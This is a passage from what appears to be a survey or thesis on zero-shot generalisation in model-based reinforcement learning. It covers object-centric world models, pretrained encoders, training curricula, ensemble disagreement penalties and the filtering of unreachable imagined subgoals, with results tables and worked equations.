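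*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano et al., 2025) tested DLPWM, a model that does this without labels. DLPWM represents an image as a set of particles, each with a position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. It predicts how the particles change after an action, and a policy trains on the predictions as in DreamerV3. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to lift objects of three shapes and three colours. The researchers trained the world models on seven of the nine combinations and tested them on the other two.

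The table gives the image error on a learned measure of visual difference called LPIPS, where lower is better.

| Model | Reconstruction, familiar combinations | Reconstruction, new combinations | 15-step prediction, familiar | 15-step prediction, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLPWM | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.110 | 0.118 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.118 |

DLPWM reconstructed new combinations more accurately than DreamerV3 but predicted them no better. DreamerV3, which does not represent objects separately, did not get worse on them either, so this test was too easy to show whether representing objects separately helps a model generalise.

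On the standard task of lifting a cube, both versions of the DLPWM agent learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but struggled to grasp and lift it, and they earned less reward than DreamerV3. This was the training task, so a change of distribution did not cause the failure. These results are based on only two training runs per version.

Ferraro and colleagues suspect that the model fails to keep objects separate when they touch. They examined 39 contacts between the arm and the object and found that the object's representation began to change up to ten frames before the arm touched it. This could give the policy false information just when it needs to be precise. They propose smoothing each object's representation over time but did not test whether this restores performance. The world models in AnyGoal also had particular trouble with contact, including those that received exact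 positions and did not have to find objects in an image.

A new colour or shape does not change how many objects interact, so this experiment does not test a size shift. The block-stacking agent of Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner is more relevant because it solved problems with far more blocks than it had trained on. However, its designers gave it the blocks, the relations between them and the exact rules, so its success does not show that an agent can generalise to more blocks when it must also find the objects and learn the rules. Ferraro and colleagues say that other recent object-based agents have improved on relational tasks but often fail to generalise beyond their training distribution.

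Training the object encoder beforehand avoids learning the objects and the task together. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) introduces ObjectZero, an agent that combines a frozen object encoder with an object-based world model. The paper argues that such models predict more accurately and generalise better than models with a single entangled state. There is reason for caution, because DLPWM's good predictions did not lead to good control, and the staged planner on the lava boards did worse when its encoder was frozen before value learning.

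### Why pretrained visual features did not help

A much broader test of frozen encoders also gave disappointing results. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced most of the image encoder in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 with vision networks already trained on large image collections. These included CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The researchers trained agents on ten tasks involving simulated movement, robot manipulation and navigation, then tested them on variations held out of training. In most of the movement and manipulation tasks, they held out 20% of the possible colours, sizes or object arrangements.

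Agents that learned their visual features from scratch usually did better than those with pretrained features, on both familiar and held-out variations. Even an encoder pretrained on images from the same tasks did not help. Among the pretrained encoders, those trained on more diverse images tended to generalise better, while training with captions made little difference.

To find out why, Schneider and colleagues measured prediction errors on 200 recorded trajectories from a pendulum task. Models with pretrained features predicted future states about as well as those trained from scratch, but generally predicted rewards less accurately. Across encoders, task performance had a correlation of −0.66 with reward error and a statistically insignificant −0.22 with state error. The performance scores came from other tasks, so these correlations are only suggestive. They fit the idea that a general-purpose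 encoder may represent a scene well but omit or scatter the information that determines the reward.

The researchers deliberately limited the study to visual shifts. Changing the colours in a robot's task poses a different problem from adding more obstacles. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether pretrained features help under difficulty shifts, but they do undermine the assumption that an agent will generalise if its encoder does.

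### Matching objects to a written description

Another approach is to tell the agent what each object does. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) tested this in MESSENGER, a game on a 10×10 grid. The agent must collect a message from one character and deliver it to another while avoiding an enemy. The characters' roles and movements vary between games, and a short manual describes them. For example, it may identify the ferry chasing the agent as an enemy.

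Their model, LED-WM, uses attention to match each character to a sentence. It compares the sentences with the character's symbol and with a record of how the character has moved. For each time step, this record contains the number

$$D = \frac{p_i^t-p_a^t}{\lVert p_i^t-p_a^t\rVert}\cdot\frac{p_i^t-p_i^{t-1}}{\lVert p_i^t-p_i^{t-1}\rVert}$$

where $p_i^t$ and $p_a^t$ are the positions of the character and the agent at time *t*. The result is 1 if the character is moving directly away from the agent and −1 if it is moving directly towards it. The model places the matched description at the character's position on the grid, and most of what follows works as in DreamerV3.

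The table compares win rates on unseen games with those of two model-free agents, CRL and EMMA. One version of EMMA trained on easier stages before each harder one. The test games in every stage have new wording, new groups of characters and new roles for them.

| Stage | What else is different | LED-WM | CRL | EMMA | EMMA, easier stages first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Very short games | 100% | 88% | 85% | 88% |
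| S2-dev | Same mix of movements as in training | 97% | – | – | – |
| S2 | New mixes of movements | 52% | 76% | 45% | 95% |
| S3 | Five characters, in training and at test | 35% | 32% | 10% | 22% |

In stage S2, every training game has one character that chases the agent, one that flees and one that stands still. Test games combine these same movements in new ways, such as having three chasers. LED-WM's win rate was 45 points lower on the new combinations than on games with the familiar mix, even though object-based models should handle this kind of change well.

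EMMA won 95% of the S2 test games after training on easier stages, so the games are winnable even with three chasers, and the added difficulty cannot explain most of LED-WM's shortfall. Nguyen and Lee suggest that LED-WM learned accidental associations between characters and roles, such as a dog always being the goal. CRL has a mechanism to prevent this.

LED-WM did better on MESSENGER-WM, a related benchmark whose training games include more than one mix of movements. Its average scores in three kinds of unseen game were 1.31, 1.15 and 1.16. The best scores for an earlier language-conditioned world model, which needed expert demonstrations, were 1.18, 0.96 and 0.62. LED-WM averaged 1.5 in stage S1 of the original game, where it won every time. Matching objects to descriptions seems to help, but the model still needs training games that separate one object's behaviour from another's.

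Nguyen and Lee also used the world model to prepare the policy for a test game. Given the opening position and the manual, the model generated 60 imagined games for each policy update, and the policy trained on them. The average score rose only from 1.448 to 1.451 in S2-dev, and from −0.11 to −0.01 in S3, where results varied too much between runs for the difference to mean much. Because this training changes the policy's parameters, the test is no longer zero-shot in the sense used so far.

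### Planning through subgoals

Better object representations do not shorten the route an agent has to plan, and with three actions there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of 20 moves. Zhao developed an agent called Skipper that avoids searching one move at a time. It builds a small graph of intermediate states, called checkpoints, and plans over the graph. A graph with 12 checkpoints has at most 132 one-way connections.

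Skipper proposes checkpoints with a generator that separates what stays the same during an episode from what changes. On the lava board, these could be the map and the agent's position. In training, the generator takes the map from one moment in an episode and the position from another, and learns to reconstruct the full state at the second moment. On a new board, it combines the current map with sampled positions to produce states the agent might reach, without predicting how the agent would get there.

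A low-level policy learns to travel from one checkpoint to another. For each connection, Skipper estimates the reward the agent will collect on the way and the discount that will apply to everything after it arrives. It learns these estimates from past experience by treating states the agent happened to reach as if they had been its targets. The estimates use a bottleneck similar to the one on the lava boards, but this one selects patches of the processed image according to the connection being evaluated. Skipper then removes redundant checkpoints and overly long connections, finds the best path through the graph, and heads for the first checkpoint on it.

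Suppose the direct connection to the goal has an estimated value of 0.20, because the low-level policy often falls into lava on the way. A detour through checkpoint A has no reward on the first stretch, a discount of 0.59, and a reward of 0.53 on the second stretch. Its value is 0 + 0.59 × 0.53 ≈ 0.31, so Skipper heads for A. Checkpoints help because short journeys are easier to learn than long ones. With a perfect low-level policy, Skipper could always aim straight for the goal and wouldn't need them.

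Skipper estimates the distribution of travel times and calculates the average discount from it, because discounting the average time would give the wrong answer. If a journey takes five steps half the time and 15 steps the other half, the average is ten steps, and with γ = 0.9 the discount for ten steps is 0.35. The true average discount is (0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁵)/2, or about 0.40. The estimate also reflects danger, because Skipper treats a journey that ends in lava as infinitely long, which makes its discount zero. If the agent arrives in five steps half the time and dies otherwise, the average discount is about 0.30.

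Zhao proves that small errors in the connections cause limited errors in the value of a plan. If the estimated rewards are off by at most a share $\epsilon_v$ of the range of possible values, $v_{\text{range}}$, and the estimated discounts by at most $\epsilon_\gamma$, then the error in the plan's value is at most about

$$\frac{\epsilon_v\,v_{\text{range}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\epsilon_\gamma\,v_{\text{range}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

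With γ = 0.9, values between 0 and 1, $\epsilon_v$ = 0.001 and $\epsilon_\gamma$ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.02. With γ = 0.99 and the same errors, $\epsilon_\gamma$ is no longer much smaller than (1 − γ)², so the theorem's condition fails. The formula then gives 1.1, which is more than the whole range of values.

The formula covers the case where checkpoints are only one step apart. If every stretch takes at least ten steps, the same derivation works with γ¹⁰ in place of γ, and at γ = 0.99 the bound falls back to about 0.02. Errors therefore add up less when checkpoints are widely spaced, provided the agent can estimate long stretches as accurately as short ones. That may not hold on a denser board, where an agent that learned its estimates on open boards could underestimate the time between two nearby checkpoints separated by a wall of lava.

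The theorem also concerns only the accuracy of the plan's estimated value for the current low-level policy, which can still perform badly when the estimates are accurate. And the theorem assumes that the agent can reach every checkpoint, but a generator can propose unreachable states, as discussed in the section on test-time remedies.

In the main comparison, Zhao trained agents on only 50 tasks and tested them on unfamiliar ones over a range of difficulties; a further study varied the number of training tasks. Zhao reports that Skipper generalised significantly better in most cases than the baselines, which included two earlier agents that use subgoals, LEAP (2019) and Director (2022). Subgoals alone therefore do not explain Skipper's advantage. Skipper also differs from the other agents in how it proposes checkpoints, estimates connections and selects information, and the comparison alone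 cannot show which of these matters most.

Training on 50 tasks is a tougher test than the earlier lava experiments in one respect, because the agents can memorise the training maps. The tests are still narrow in other respects, because they use small gridworlds with a reward only at the end, and Skipper always includes the goal as one of its checkpoints, so it never has to discover the goal.

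## Does more varied or better ordered training help?

Skipper's main comparison used only 50 training tasks. An agent may need thousands of levels before it plays new ones as well as familiar ones, even when the new ones are no harder. A level generator can supply that many, but few of them may resemble the hardest test levels, so researchers have also tried choosing which levels an agent trains on and in what order.

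### How many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) made this need clear with an experiment in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end and dies if it hits an obstacle. The researchers trained some model-free agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so agents with the same type of network differed only in the variety of levels they saw. The researchers repeated the experiment in RandomMazes, where the mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 cells and the agent sees only the 9×9 cells around it.

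The table gives the percentage of levels solved, first for training levels and then for unseen ones.

| Training levels | CoinRun, three-layer network | CoinRun, deeper network | RandomMazes, deeper network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | – |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
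| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 / 99.1 |
| New level every episode | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

In CoinRun, the deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap below two points, and the three-layer network needed 16,000. In the mazes, the gap was still 12 points after training on 16,000 levels. MuZero also did much worse on unseen levels after training on 10 or 100 levels, so planning with a learned model does not remove the need for varied training levels.

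Methods other than adding levels can also narrow the gap. With 500 CoinRun levels, standard methods against overfitting, such as penalising large network weights or masking parts of the image, all improved results on unseen levels. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any of them.

All these test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, with the same mix of difficulties. CoinRun therefore shows how many training levels an agent needs to do well across a distribution, but not how well it does on harder levels.

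### Distance from the nearest training task

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used only recorded data to train policies that control teams, such as robots in a warehouse. They then tested the policies on tasks whose layouts, team sizes or grid sizes differed from those in training. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the average test score by 1.3 to 5.4, depending on the environment. In the warehouse, recording more experience on the same tasks improved training scores but hardly affected test scores, which matches what Mediratta and colleagues found for single agents in 2024.

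To explain this, Hidaoui and colleagues derive a bound on the policy's regret on a new task *z*:

$$\text{Regret}(z) \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2L\,\min_i d(z_i, z).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is an upper bound on the policy's regret on every training task, and $d(z_i,z)$ is the distance between training task $z_i$ and the new one. The constant $L$ limits how much any policy's return can change per unit of distance. The factor of 2 appears because moving from the new task to the nearest training task can change the returns of both the agent's policy and the new task's best policy, each by up to $L$ times the distance.

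With $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ = 0.05, $L$ = 0.2 and a distance of 0.5, the bound is 0.25. A larger network can reduce only the training error, and cutting that to 0.01 lowers the bound to 0.21. Adding a training task at a distance of 0.1 instead lowers the bound to 0.09. The experiments are consistent with this. In the warehouse, scores on the training tasks fell as the researchers added more of them, but test scores kept rising. Larger networks trained on the same data also did better on test tasks, up to a point.

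The bound assumes that similar tasks give any policy similar returns. Hidaoui and colleagues warn that this may fail for combinatorial tasks, where a small change can alter the structure abruptly. On the lava board, one extra lava cell can block the agent's route and cut its return from 0.66 to 0. The distance measure they suggest adds to the problem because it uses only the largest difference in rewards and transitions. If each map counts as a task and γ = 0.9, two maps are 9 units apart whether they differ in one lava cell or in 40. Adding maps to the training set then brings it no closer to a new map unless one of the added maps is identical to the new one.

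The bound therefore cannot explain why more mazes helped so much in RandomMazes. It also applies only to policies, because Hidaoui and colleagues did not study world models. A world model that has learned what a single lava cell does can be accurate even on a map that is, by this measure, far from every training map.

### Replaying the levels that teach most

A curriculum chooses training levels according to what the agent can still learn from them. Jiang and colleagues introduced one widely used method, Prioritized Level Replay, in 2021.

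1. The agent plays a newly generated level, and the method gives the level a score for how much the agent could still learn from it.
2. The level goes into a buffer with its score and a record of when the agent last played it.
3. For the next episode, the method either generates another level or replays one from the buffer, favouring levels with high scores and those the agent has not played for a while.
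4. After a replay, the method updates the level's score. As the agent masters a level, its score falls and other levels take its place.

Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, applied this inside a world model. They recorded a million transitions from 200 levels of each of seven Procgen games, using expert, mediocre and random play. They trained a world model on these recordings, froze it, and trained an agent entirely on its rollouts. A "level" here is a recorded starting state together with a rollout length of between 5 and 22 steps. The agent replays a stored level half the time and tries a random one otherwise. The score for a rollout of *T* steps is

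$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} G_t, \qquad G_t = \max(0,\delta_t)+\gamma\lambda\,G_{t+1}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $\delta_t$ measures how much better step *t* turned out than the value estimate predicted. $G_t$ adds up the good surprises from step *t* to the end of the rollout, and λ controls how much the later ones count. If the agent values a state at 0.3 and moves to one it values at 0.6, then $\delta_t$ is 0.24 with γ = 0.9. If it dies instead, $\delta_t$ is −0.3 and counts as 0. The score therefore favours states that the agent undervalues, which is useful if its estimates are too low on the only safe route. But an unexpected death adds nothing to a level's priority.

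The researchers compared their agent with six methods that learn from the same recordings without a world model, and with agents trained on random rollouts instead of a curriculum. The table gives average returns on unseen levels.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random rollouts | World model with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
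| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

With random rollouts, the world model performed almost no better than the best of the other methods, which in most games was imitating the recorded play. Adding the curriculum raised scores by 0.72 to 1.67 points. Late in training, the curriculum also began selecting longer rollouts in CoinRun, although nobody had programmed it to.

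These results come from three training runs per agent. The test levels are unseen but not deliberately harder, and the study gives no scores on the training levels, so the size of the gap between training and test performance is unknown. The curriculum can set only where a rollout starts and how long it lasts, so if the 200 recorded levels contain no crowded maps, it has no direct way to produce one.

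### Collecting data where the model is wrong

When the agent can still collect real data, a curriculum can choose environments by the world model's errors. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) introduces WAKER, which estimates the model's error in each environment setting and collects data more often where the estimate is high. An exploration policy gathers the data without any reward, the world model trains on them, and imagined rollouts update the error estimates. Once researchers specify a task, a policy trains inside the world model. Exploring without a goal also avoids the bias that AnyGoal revealed in models trained on an expert's goal-directed data.

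The justification is another bound on regret. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any task in a given environment,

$$\text{Regret} \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\times \text{model error},$$

where the model error is the average share of probability assigned to the wrong next states, measured under the exploration policy that exposes the most error. Reducing the largest error across environments therefore limits the worst regret. With γ = 0.9, an average error of 0.01 allows a regret of 3.6 when the highest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the same error gives a bound of 396, which is useless because returns cannot exceed 100.

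Rigter and colleagues report that WAKER outperformed several baselines on simulated control tasks and produced policies that generalised better to out-of-distribution environments. The bound makes the strong assumption that the agent can find the best policy inside the model for every environment. This is a particular concern for harder levels, since Dyna made no significant gain on the turned lava boards even with the true model.

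Several recent methods also use the model's prediction error to guide training. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) estimates this error from the disagreement among several models and picks the next environment to reduce the worst case. However, models trained on the same narrow data can agree on a wrong prediction. Some events are also too random for any model to predict, so *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards the agent according to how far the current error exceeds the error expected to remain after training.

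In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) measure error directly by comparing a world model's predictions with what happens in Minecraft. They train a policy to find action sequences that the model predicts badly, with a penalty for straying from human-like play, and then train the model on what the policy finds. When the penalty was weak, the policy learned to swing the camera about, which produced large errors but little useful data. With a stronger penalty, the model predicted held-out tasks better than one given the same amount of extra training on ordinary play. The researchers used different settings for different tests, choosing those they expected to do best on each. They measured prediction error but did not test whether an agent using the model succeeded more often.

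In robotics, *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) uses planner exploitation to collect training data. It trains policies that earn falsely high returns inside the model, runs them on the real robot, and retrains the model on the results. It ran seven rounds of this on a humanoid robot. *PlayWorld* (2026) instead changes the order of the data, starting with common movements through free space and gradually adding rare contacts. It reports better predictions of contact, where the AnyGoal models were weakest.

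### An early test beyond the training range

*Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) tested whether choosing difficult tasks helps a model extrapolate. Its method, AdMRL, starts with a random task and trains a world model and policy on it. For each later task, it first trains a policy using only the existing model, then collects real data and improves both. The difference in return between the initial and improved policies shows how badly the old model served that task. AdMRL calculates which change to the task would increase this difference, moves the task in that direction and repeats.

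In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run at a target velocity. The training targets lay in the square [−3, 3]², meaning between −3 and 3 in each of two directions, and the test targets lay on the edge of the larger square [−5, 5]². Two comparison agents used the same model-based training but drew their tasks at random, one uniformly and one from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. AdMRL came much closer to the best possible return on the test targets, and its model predicted the robot's motion there more accurately.

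AdMRL quickly moved its training targets to the edge of the training square, where they are closest to the test targets. Of 20 uniform draws, about six would fall within 0.5 of the edge. Only about one in 40 draws from the normal distribution would fall that far out, so the agent trained on those draws might never have practised a fast run.

AdMRL knows the reward function and trains a new policy for each test target, so this was not a zero-shot test of a fixed policy. The main comparison also allowed 6,000 steps of real data on each target. The result is better evidence that the world model extrapolated than that a policy did. Running slightly faster is a gradual change, unlike adding a lava cell that closes a route.

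### A curriculum that stalled

Gradually raising the difficulty does not always get an agent to the hardest levels. In *ForagerSim*, Musil, Kotík and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 in a maze whose four arms lead to smaller mazes. The agent must find a well that holds rewards, return to its home well, and then look for another. It sees only its surroundings, so it must remember the way home. When trained directly on the full maze, DreamerV3 earned an average return of 272, compared with 1,133 for a human player.

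The researchers then introduced a difficulty setting from 0 to 1 that controlled the length of the arms and the number of rooms. It rose by 0.025 after each successful episode and fell by 0.025 after each failure. For the standard agent and three versions with different memory settings, the difficulty levelled off between 0.4 and 0.6. Because the steps up and down are equal, it levels off where the agent succeeds about half the time. These agents could therefore probably solve some harder mazes, but not reliably enough to keep advancing.

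Musil and colleagues do not report how the curriculum agents scored on the full maze, so the experiment does not show whether the curriculum was better than direct training. They suspect that DreamerV3 does not learn to build and use a map, in which case a better order of levels would not be enough.

Training on easier levels first worked much better for the model-free agents in AMaze and for EMMA, whose success rates roughly doubled. In both cases, the agents' success shows that the final levels were within their abilities.

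### When easier training wins

Training on the test conditions is not always best. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) built 60 variations of simplified PacMan, Pong and Breakout. In many of them, they added noise to the transition probabilities, so that the game sometimes jumped to a state its normal rules would not allow. They trained some agents on the noisy game and others on the original, then tested both groups on the noisy game. In several cases the agents trained without noise did better, including on PacMan boards of different difficulty. They also sometimes did better when the test game had ghosts that could teleport.

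Most of these agents trained for only 1,000 episodes and used tabular methods, which store a separate value for every state and action. In theory, tabular Q-learning finds the best policy for its training game if it explores enough and gradually reduces its learning rate. An agent trained on the test game should therefore lose only if its learning is incomplete or unstable. Noise can cause both problems because the same action then leads to different outcomes, and the agent needs more experience to average them.

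Bono and colleagues found that the noise-free agents tended to do worse than the other group when the two groups had explored different states and actions. This makes sense, since an agent cannot learn the value of something it never tried. But their explanation implies a negative correlation between the difference in exploration and the advantage of noise-free training, and they report a positive one, which makes the evidence less clear. One of the definitions may be wrong.

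These shifts changed the rules rather than the difficulty, and the agents had no world model. A model trained without noise would treat the strange jumps as impossible. Still, the effect is a reason to compare training on hard levels with training on easier ones before assuming that the training levels closest to the test are best.

### When to train on the hard cases

Varied training at ordinary difficulty may be enough for some parts of the agent to generalise but not others. Even on lava boards with a density of 0.35, a few cells are almost surrounded by lava, so training on more boards provides many examples of such cells. That may be enough for a world model that makes local predictions.

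The value estimate depends on the whole board, and boards with heavy lava are much rarer. An 8×8 board has 48 cells between its starting and goal columns. If each holds lava with a probability of 0.35, about one board in 200 has as much lava as a typical board at a density of 0.55. On a 12×12 board, which has 120 such cells, about six in a million do. The guarantee of a safe route makes such boards even rarer at both sizes. More boards from the same generator would therefore hardly help a large-board agent learn the value of crowded layouts, so its training set needs crowded boards added deliberately.

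Varied training can still help somewhat. In the drone experiment, the agents trained on constantly changing layouts coped best when the number of obstacles doubled, although the study did not test how much more training on the crowded layouts would have helped.

Hard levels are most useful once the agent solves some of them, because it learns little from a level it never solves when the only reward is at the goal. Until then, easier levels can teach the skills the hard ones require, as they did in AMaze. If the agent stops improving well below the target difficulty, as DreamerV3 did in ForagerSim, its memory or planning may need to change before more levels can help.

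An agent trained on harder levels, with densities up to 0.55, may do well at 0.55 without having learned to extrapolate. To measure extrapolation, researchers have to test it on still harder levels that they didn't use in training or in any decision about the curriculum.

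## What can be done at test time?

Training on harder levels helps only if someone knows beforehand that the agent will face them. An agent that meets a harder level unprepared can change how it uses its predictions, by giving less weight to uncertain ones, ignoring imagined states it cannot reach, or comparing several actions by their imagined results. It can also use extra policies for changes it recognises, but it has to learn them first.

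### Penalising disagreement between models

A single world model usually gives no warning when its predictions are unreliable. One remedy is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting weights. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. Park and Levine (2023), in *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL*, subtract the largest disagreement between any two models from the predicted reward:

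$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda \max_{i,j}\lVert \mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mu_i(s,a)$ is the next state that model $i$ predicts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three models predict that one action will move a robot to position 2.0, 2.1 or 2.4, with a reward of 0.9. The largest difference between the predicted positions is 0.4, whose square is 0.16. For a second action, they predict positions of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, with a reward of 0.7, and the squared difference is 0.01. The planner subtracts λ times the squared difference from each reward. With λ = 2, the penalised rewards are 0.58 and 0.68, so the planner takes the second action. With λ = 1, they are 0.74 and 0.69, so it takes the first.

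The penalty addresses planner overfitting caused by model errors. It does not correct wrong value estimates, which were the more likely problem on the turned lava boards. It adds computation mainly because every imagined step requires a prediction from each model.

Longer routes can also make the penalty too strong. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every step across unfamiliar ground incurs a penalty of 0.02. A goal five steps away is worth 0.66, and the discounted penalties on the way add up to 0.08. For a goal 18 steps away, the penalties add up to 0.170 and the goal is worth 0.167, so the agent would do better to stay on familiar ground. If all the routes on a crowded board are about equally unfamiliar, they incur similar penalties per step, so the penalties do little to help the planner identify a safe route.

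An ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. If $y$ is the true outcome and $\bar{\mu}$ the average prediction of $E$ models, their mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i}(\mu_i-y)^2 = \underbrace{(\bar{\mu}-y)^2}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i}(\mu_i-\bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Disagreement between the models in an ensemble does not measure the error they share. If three models predict 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 and the true value is 3.0, the squared error of their mean is 0.81, but the variance of their predictions is less than 0.01. Models trained on the same expert's data could all learn to ignore the action. They would then all predict that a fatal step is safe, and a penalty based on disagreement would be zero.

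Park and Levine's experiments show that planning can fail despite the penalty. They trained world models of simulated robots before specifying any task, then used the models on 13 tasks in seven environments. In the four-legged Ant environment, planning with ordinary models failed because prediction errors often led the robot to flip over. Substantial prediction errors remained even when the networks had 2,048 units per layer instead of 256, although the simulation has no randomness.

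Park and Levine avoid some of these errors by limiting the agent to actions whose results are easy to predict. Their agent succeeded in Ant. An ordinary model trained on the data this agent had collected, combined with the penalty, worked for a simulated running robot but not in environments where the robot could fall. Park and Levine explain that the penalty prevents only short-term departures from familiar states, while an apparently harmless action can make the robot lose its balance later. Limiting the actions may also rule out a manoeuvre that a harder level requires.

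All the main comparisons include the penalty, so they do not show how much it helps. The researchers also tuned λ separately for each method, task and controller, which an agent facing an unknown level could not do. The test tasks had new reward functions but were not harder versions of training tasks.

*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Haiyang Zhao, 2026; not the Zhao who wrote the thesis) reports less encouraging results for penalties. In this study of image-based agents, planning penalties are among several methods that either failed to improve control after a shift or made it worse in the original environment. The paper gives no figures for the penalties, but the explanation is plausible: a penalty can mark a situation as unusual without giving the planner a better action.

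### Keeping rollouts short

A planner can also limit the damage from an inaccurate model by looking only a few steps ahead, so that errors compound over fewer steps. Background planners do the same during training. MBPO, for example, starts short rollouts from states the agent has visited in the real environment.

Park and Levine trained policies on imagined episodes of up to 200 steps, keeping the disagreement penalty. With ordinary models, these policies earned much less reward in the real environment than the models had predicted, and they did worse than policies trained on short rollouts.

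However, shorter rollouts make the planner rely more on the value estimate. With γ = 0.9, the value at the end of a five-step rollout is weighted by 0.59 in the planner's score, compared with 0.12 after 20 steps. Short rollouts therefore suit an agent with a poor model and good value estimates. The lava planner seemed to have the opposite problem, and its success with five model calls does not show that short rollouts are best on harder boards. Park and Levine did not test rollout length on harder or larger levels either.

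### Rejecting imagined goals that the agent cannot reach

Some planners imagine distant states to aim for instead of predicting every step. Skipper, for example, plans through checkpoints proposed by a generator. The generator can propose states that the agent cannot reach, and the planner may then plan a route that depends on them. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to filter out such targets, and Zhao's thesis gives more detail.

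They distinguish two kinds of unreachable target, using a game in which the agent crosses a field of lava to collect a sword and a shield, then fights a monster. Approaching the monster without both items ends the episode, and the agent cannot drop an item after picking it up.

- A permanently infeasible target is a state that never occurs in the environment, such as a board with no agent on it.
- A temporarily infeasible target is a real state that the agent cannot reach from its present one. After it picks up the sword, for instance, every state in which it has no sword is out of reach for the rest of the episode.

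About 3% of the targets proposed for Skipper were permanently infeasible, and about 5% were temporarily infeasible. Even these low rates can affect many plans. If each of ten proposed targets has an independent 8% chance of being infeasible, there is a 57% chance that at least one is. The planner may also favour such a target, because the agent has never been there to correct an overestimate of its value.

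The filter is a separate network, called a feasibility evaluator, which estimates how many steps the agent's current policy needs to reach a target. If $D(s,g)$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to target $g$, and the agent has just moved from $s$ to $s'$, the update is

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \text{ matches the target},\\ \infty & \text{if the episode ends at } s' \text{ without a match},\\ 1 + D(s',g) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

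For an unreachable target, the first case never occurs, so repeated updates raise the estimate. The evaluator predicts a probability for each number of steps, not just an average. If it gives a 10% chance of arriving in three steps, 60% in four and 10% in five, the chance of arriving within five steps is 80%.

In the experiments, the evaluator had 16 output bins. The last bin covered both journeys too long for the other bins and targets the agent never reaches, so the evaluator could not distinguish a target 20 steps away from an impossible one. A larger board has more distant targets, so the evaluator might need more bins there.

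### Teaching the evaluator what is impossible

The evaluator needs training examples that pair a starting state with a target. Researchers usually create them by hindsight relabelling, which takes a recorded step and treats another state as if it had been the agent's target. The source of that state determines what the evaluator can learn.

| Source of the target | What it teaches | What it leaves out |
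|---|---|---|
| Later in the same episode | How long reachable targets take | Impossible targets |
| Any point in the same episode | Also that some earlier states are now out of reach | Targets outside that episode |
| Other episodes on the same training level | More distant targets, and real states that are out of reach | States that never occur |
| The generator | Targets the planner will actually consider, including invented states | Real states the generator seldom proposes |

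For example, suppose the agent collected the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. A step from the first episode, after the agent picked up the sword, can be paired with a state from the second in which it has only the shield. The agent cannot get from the first of these states to the second, and no single episode would contain both.

The main version takes half its targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes on the same level and a quarter from the generator. Training more on distant or impossible targets leaves less training for nearby ones, which matter most for planning. Running the generator during training also requires extra computation.

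### Results with goal-based planners and Dyna

Zhao tested the evaluator with Skipper on 12×12 boards of the sword-and-shield game. As in the thesis's other later experiments, the training boards had a lava density of 0.4 and the test boards ranged from 0.25 to 0.55. The agent could start almost anywhere in training, but in every test it started at the edge furthest from the monster, without the sword or shield, so the tests often also required longer routes.

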